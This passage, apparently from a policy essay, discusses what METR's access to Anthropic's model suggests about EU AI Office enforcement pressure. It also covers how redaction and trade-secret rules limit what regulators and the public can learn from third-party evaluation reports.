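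METR's access might also be weak evidence about enforcement pressure. Anthropic let METR in even though METR gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, which had gained its new powers ten days before the work started. But Anthropic may have trusted METR to keep its secrets, and the right to redact would have limited what any regulator could learn from the published report.

A government with a legal right of access could obtain the redacted evidence. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for what METR had to leave out, at least where it concerned the risks of a model sold in Europe, and could fine the company for refusing. But the EU's AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the public might never see the evidence. Outside scientists would then have to trust the Office's interpretation of it, as they now have to trust METR's.
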